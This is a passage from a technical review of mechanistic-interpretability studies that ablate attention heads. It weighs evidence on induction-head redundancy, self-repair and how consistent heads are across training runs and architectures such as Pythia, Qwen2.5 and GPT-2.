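The first layer also had redundant heads. Three of them attended to the previous token, and any one of the three was enough for at least one strong induction head to do better than chance. Singh and colleagues also trained versions of the model with only one head in the second layer. These learned the task just as well but more slowly, so the extra heads may exist because they speed up training.

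It is less clear whether large models can replace lost induction heads. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair, but Gong's experiments suggest otherwise. In eight models from six families, Gong looked for heads that became more important for continuing repeated random tokens after the main induction heads were removed. The heads Gong found accounted for the models' behaviour better than randomly chosen heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. The replacements may often be weaker induction heads, as in Singh's small model.

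Wang's number tasks did use solved examples. The writers and cancellers were nearly independent under zero ablation, which suggests that neither group compensated much for the other, but heads within a group could still have compensated for one another.

Compensation could also affect Yin and Steinhardt's main result. If the function-vector heads they left in place can do some of what the removed induction heads did, induction heads will look less important than they are in the intact model. Removing both kinds together and comparing the damage with the sum of the separate effects would measure this. The two kinds can't be fully interchangeable, though, because the strongest induction heads did not make up for the loss of function-vector heads.

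## Whether the findings carry over to other models and training runs

Most removal experiments test a single trained copy of each model, so the heads they identify could matter for in-context learning in general, only for models of that design, or only for that one set of weights. Newer studies suggest that the same kinds of heads appear in most models, but their positions and the number a model can lose may change even between training runs of the same design.

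### Six training runs of one small model

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model six times, each time from different random weights. The model has eight layers with 16 heads each. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, mixed with a retrieval task in which a text gives one of 512 codewords as a secret code and later asks for it. The model can get the code only from the prompt, but the task is closer to copying than to learning from examples, because the prompt contains no solved examples and the model practised the task in training.

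Xu looked for heads whose output became more varied as the model learned the task. A head that always attends to the same place adds much the same vector on every prompt, while a head that attends to the codeword adds a different vector for each code. Let $p_i$ be the share of a head's squared output, over 2,000 prompts, that lies along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. The measure is

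$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which is 1 for a head that uses a single direction and $k$ for a head that uses $k$ directions equally. In the run labelled s42, it rose from about 2 to more than 20 in four heads of the first layer. In the run labelled s271, the four heads that stood out were in the last two layers.

Xu then set both groups of heads to zero in both models. The table shows percentage accuracy after 4,000 training steps for s42 and 2,000 for s271.

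| Heads removed | Run s42 | Run s271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 52.6 |
| The four first-layer heads found in s42 | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| The four late heads found in s271 | 83.8 | 27.3 |
| Random heads from the last two layers | 84.4 | 51.8 |
| All 32 heads in the last two layers | 82.6 | not reported |

The s42 model hardly needed the heads in its last two layers for this task, while s271 depended on four of them. Xu concludes that both runs also share the four first-layer heads. That is doubtful, because heads are numbered arbitrarily, and head 3 in one run has no special connection to head 3 in a run that started from different random weights. Removing four other first-layer heads did no harm in s42, but Xu doesn't report this control for s271, so s271 may need its first layer in general rather than those four heads in particular. In the four remaining runs, all the heads that stood out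 were in the last three layers, which makes s42 the exception.

### What fixes the position of a head

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) tested whether the starting weights determine where induction heads form. Three runs that began with the same random layers but had different token vectors, tokenizers and orders of training text ended up with no induction heads in common. When the layers had already been trained on English, the three runs kept nearly the same induction heads, and the shared ones were exactly those that the earlier training had produced. The positions therefore seem to depend on the course of early training and to change little afterwards. In one of Xu's models, the same five induction heads remained after the training text switched from one collection of English web pages to another.

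The number of heads a task needs also varies between runs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined ten runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in their random seed. All ten predicted the right name in sentences about Mary and John at least 91% of the time. The study searched for the smallest set of heads that was enough to produce the answer on at least 90% of prompts. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set it found had five heads. For copying repeated tokens, the search found no sufficient set of fewer than 12 heads.

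These ten models have the same design and nearly the same accuracy, so a difference of a few heads between two models of different designs could be due to chance.

### Qwen2.5 and Pythia

In May 2026 Venkatesh, in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argued that a model's type of attention determines how many heads share a task. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token's query vector with the keys, then averages a third set of vectors, the values. In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. With $h$ heads and $n$ shared sets, each group has $r = h/n$ heads, and head $i$ computes

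$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor},$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer and two shared sets, so heads 0 to 5 use one set and heads 6 to 11 use the other.

Venkatesh removed heads one after another until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of removals this took.

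| Model | Predicting a name | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

None of the three tasks uses solved examples. The first two require information from the prompt, and the repeated-token task tests the copying that defines induction heads. The third, recalling that Paris is the capital of France, depends only on training.

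The difference on name prediction is no larger than the range across the ten runs of Pythia-160M, although that study measured which heads were sufficient, not how many had to be removed. The other two gaps are much wider, but the counts for factual recall are unstable. The table's count of 93 removals for Pythia-6.9B is based on facts that every model in its family knew. The count fell to 4 when the test included every fact that Pythia-6.9B knew. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper reports eight removals in its text but one in its table.

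The counts may also not be comparable. Venkatesh notes that removing a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In all three Qwen models, the head listed as most important for recalling facts is the first in its group, as expected if all the heads in a group had tied in importance. One removal would then disable six or seven heads. Six removals from Qwen2.5-7B could disable as many as 42 heads, more than the 28 that had to be removed from Pythia-6.9B.

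In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head was in the first layer both for predicting names and for recalling facts. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing that head may have damaged the model generally rather than disabling a mechanism for either task. The control for name prediction was a random head from the middle layers. It would be better to use another group in the first layer as the control, and to measure the loss on ordinary text.

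Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh acknowledges that comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of the type of attention. Grouped-query attention doesn't guarantee that in-context learning will depend mostly on a few heads. Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B both use it, yet Crosbie and Shutova found that removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced Llama's performance far more. Grouped-query attention remains a plausible explanation, but testing it would require training matched models with and without shared keys and values.

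### The five strongest induction heads in six models

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (August 2026), Richard Zhe Wang removed the same number of induction heads from each of six models. Each prompt contained a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2, the loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40.

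Richard Wang replaced the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages, then did the same for a larger group. To find the larger group, he calculated from the weights how closely the directions one head writes in align with those a later head reads. An algorithm then divided the heads into communities with many strong links, and he removed the community with the most induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the gain that each removal destroyed. The last column shows the result of removing the same number of random heads from outside the community.

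| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
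| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

The five heads accounted for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. The highest figure comes from GPT-Neo, but Richard Wang doesn't count it as evidence because removing random heads also destroyed most of that model's gain. Without GPT-Neo, the highest figure is 60.8%.

Part of the variation comes from always removing five heads, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 but only 0.7% in GPT-2-large. The share removed can't explain all of it, because Pythia-2.8B lost 41.3% of its gain when only about 0.5% of its heads were removed, while GPT-2-medium lost 4.7%.

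Removing the whole community nearly abolished copying, even in the models where removing the five strongest induction heads had little effect. In GPT-2, much of the extra damage came from removing supporting heads that can substitute for one another. Removing the head that attends most strongly to the previous token destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the other 24 destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, even though the five induction heads were still in place.

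In the larger models, the communities are too big to locate copying precisely. The one in Pythia-2.8B contains 43% of the heads. Removing the one in GPT-2-large badly damaged the model in general, raising its loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats.

The choice of measure also affects whether a model appears to copy. Venkatesh found no working induction mechanism in Pythia-160M because its loss on repeated tokens was higher than random guessing would give. In Richard Wang's test, the same model's loss fell from 24.55 nats on the first block of random text to 7.33 when the block was repeated, so the model clearly benefits from repetition even though it handles random text very badly.

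### Training that encourages induction heads

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether training that strengthens induction heads makes a model better at learning from examples. They used models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Some models saw only natural text. Others also saw sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, reverse order, or either order at random. These sequences were common early in training and gradually disappeared. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

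Sabry and Belz tested them on 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item of a list, with ten examples per prompt. These tasks are much closer to in-context learning than the copying tests are. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy, in per cent. The figure before the slash is for removing induction heads, and the one after it is for removing the same number of random heads.

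| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Same order added | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Reverse order added | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Both orders added | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every size, the models trained only on natural text depended most on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism stronger doesn't make a model rely on it, and suggest that the added sequences produced several induction heads that can stand in for one another.

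The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The smallest model trained on natural text got only 5.3% of the answers right, so its relative drop of 22.6% is only 1.2 percentage points. Shuffling the answers in its examples did not lower its score, so it wasn't learning the tasks from them. The largest models are a better test. The one trained on natural text got 20.0% right, and the one trained with same-order copies added got 15.2%. Removing induction heads lowered their accuracy by 3.9 and 2.2 points, respectively. But at this size, the model trained on natural text also formed induction heads in earlier layers, with higher peak scores there. Its greater dependence on induction heads therefore doesn't contradict the idea that stronger heads matter more.

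Comparing model sizes supports the conclusion better. The highest induction scores were close to 1 in the two smaller sizes and well below 0.5 in the largest, yet the largest model trained on natural text lost the most points.

The experiment also removed more than the stated "top 2%" of heads in each layer. No layer had more than 24 heads, so rounding up meant removing one head from every layer, or 4% to 8% of all heads. Some of those layers may have had no real induction head.

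### Kinds of heads, timing and depth

Induction heads are the finding that carries over best. *Reading Without a Reader* found at least one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.87 or more in each of eight small open models. But the score predicted poorly how much a model gained from context. The correlation was 0.57, which could be due to chance with only eight models. The contrast between induction and function-vector heads has also held in models of different designs, including those in the October 2026 replication.

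Heads also form at a fairly consistent point in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps across several Pythia models and random seeds. Their positions varied considerably, especially between models.

Even the approximate depth of induction heads varies between models. In Richard Wang's list, the five strongest induction heads in each of GPT-2 and GPT-2-large are near the middle of the model, but four of the five strongest in Pythia-2.8B are in the first seven of its 32 layers. Bansal and colleagues found no induction heads in the first 30 of OPT-66B's 64 layers.

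A list of individual heads is reliable only for the weights it came from and perhaps for models trained further from them. Finding the corresponding heads in another run requires comparing what the heads do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) does this by comparing their attention patterns, which doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. Matching heads still doesn't show that two models depend on them equally. GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium both have clear induction heads, but removing five of them eliminated most of the gain from repetition in one model and almost none in the other.
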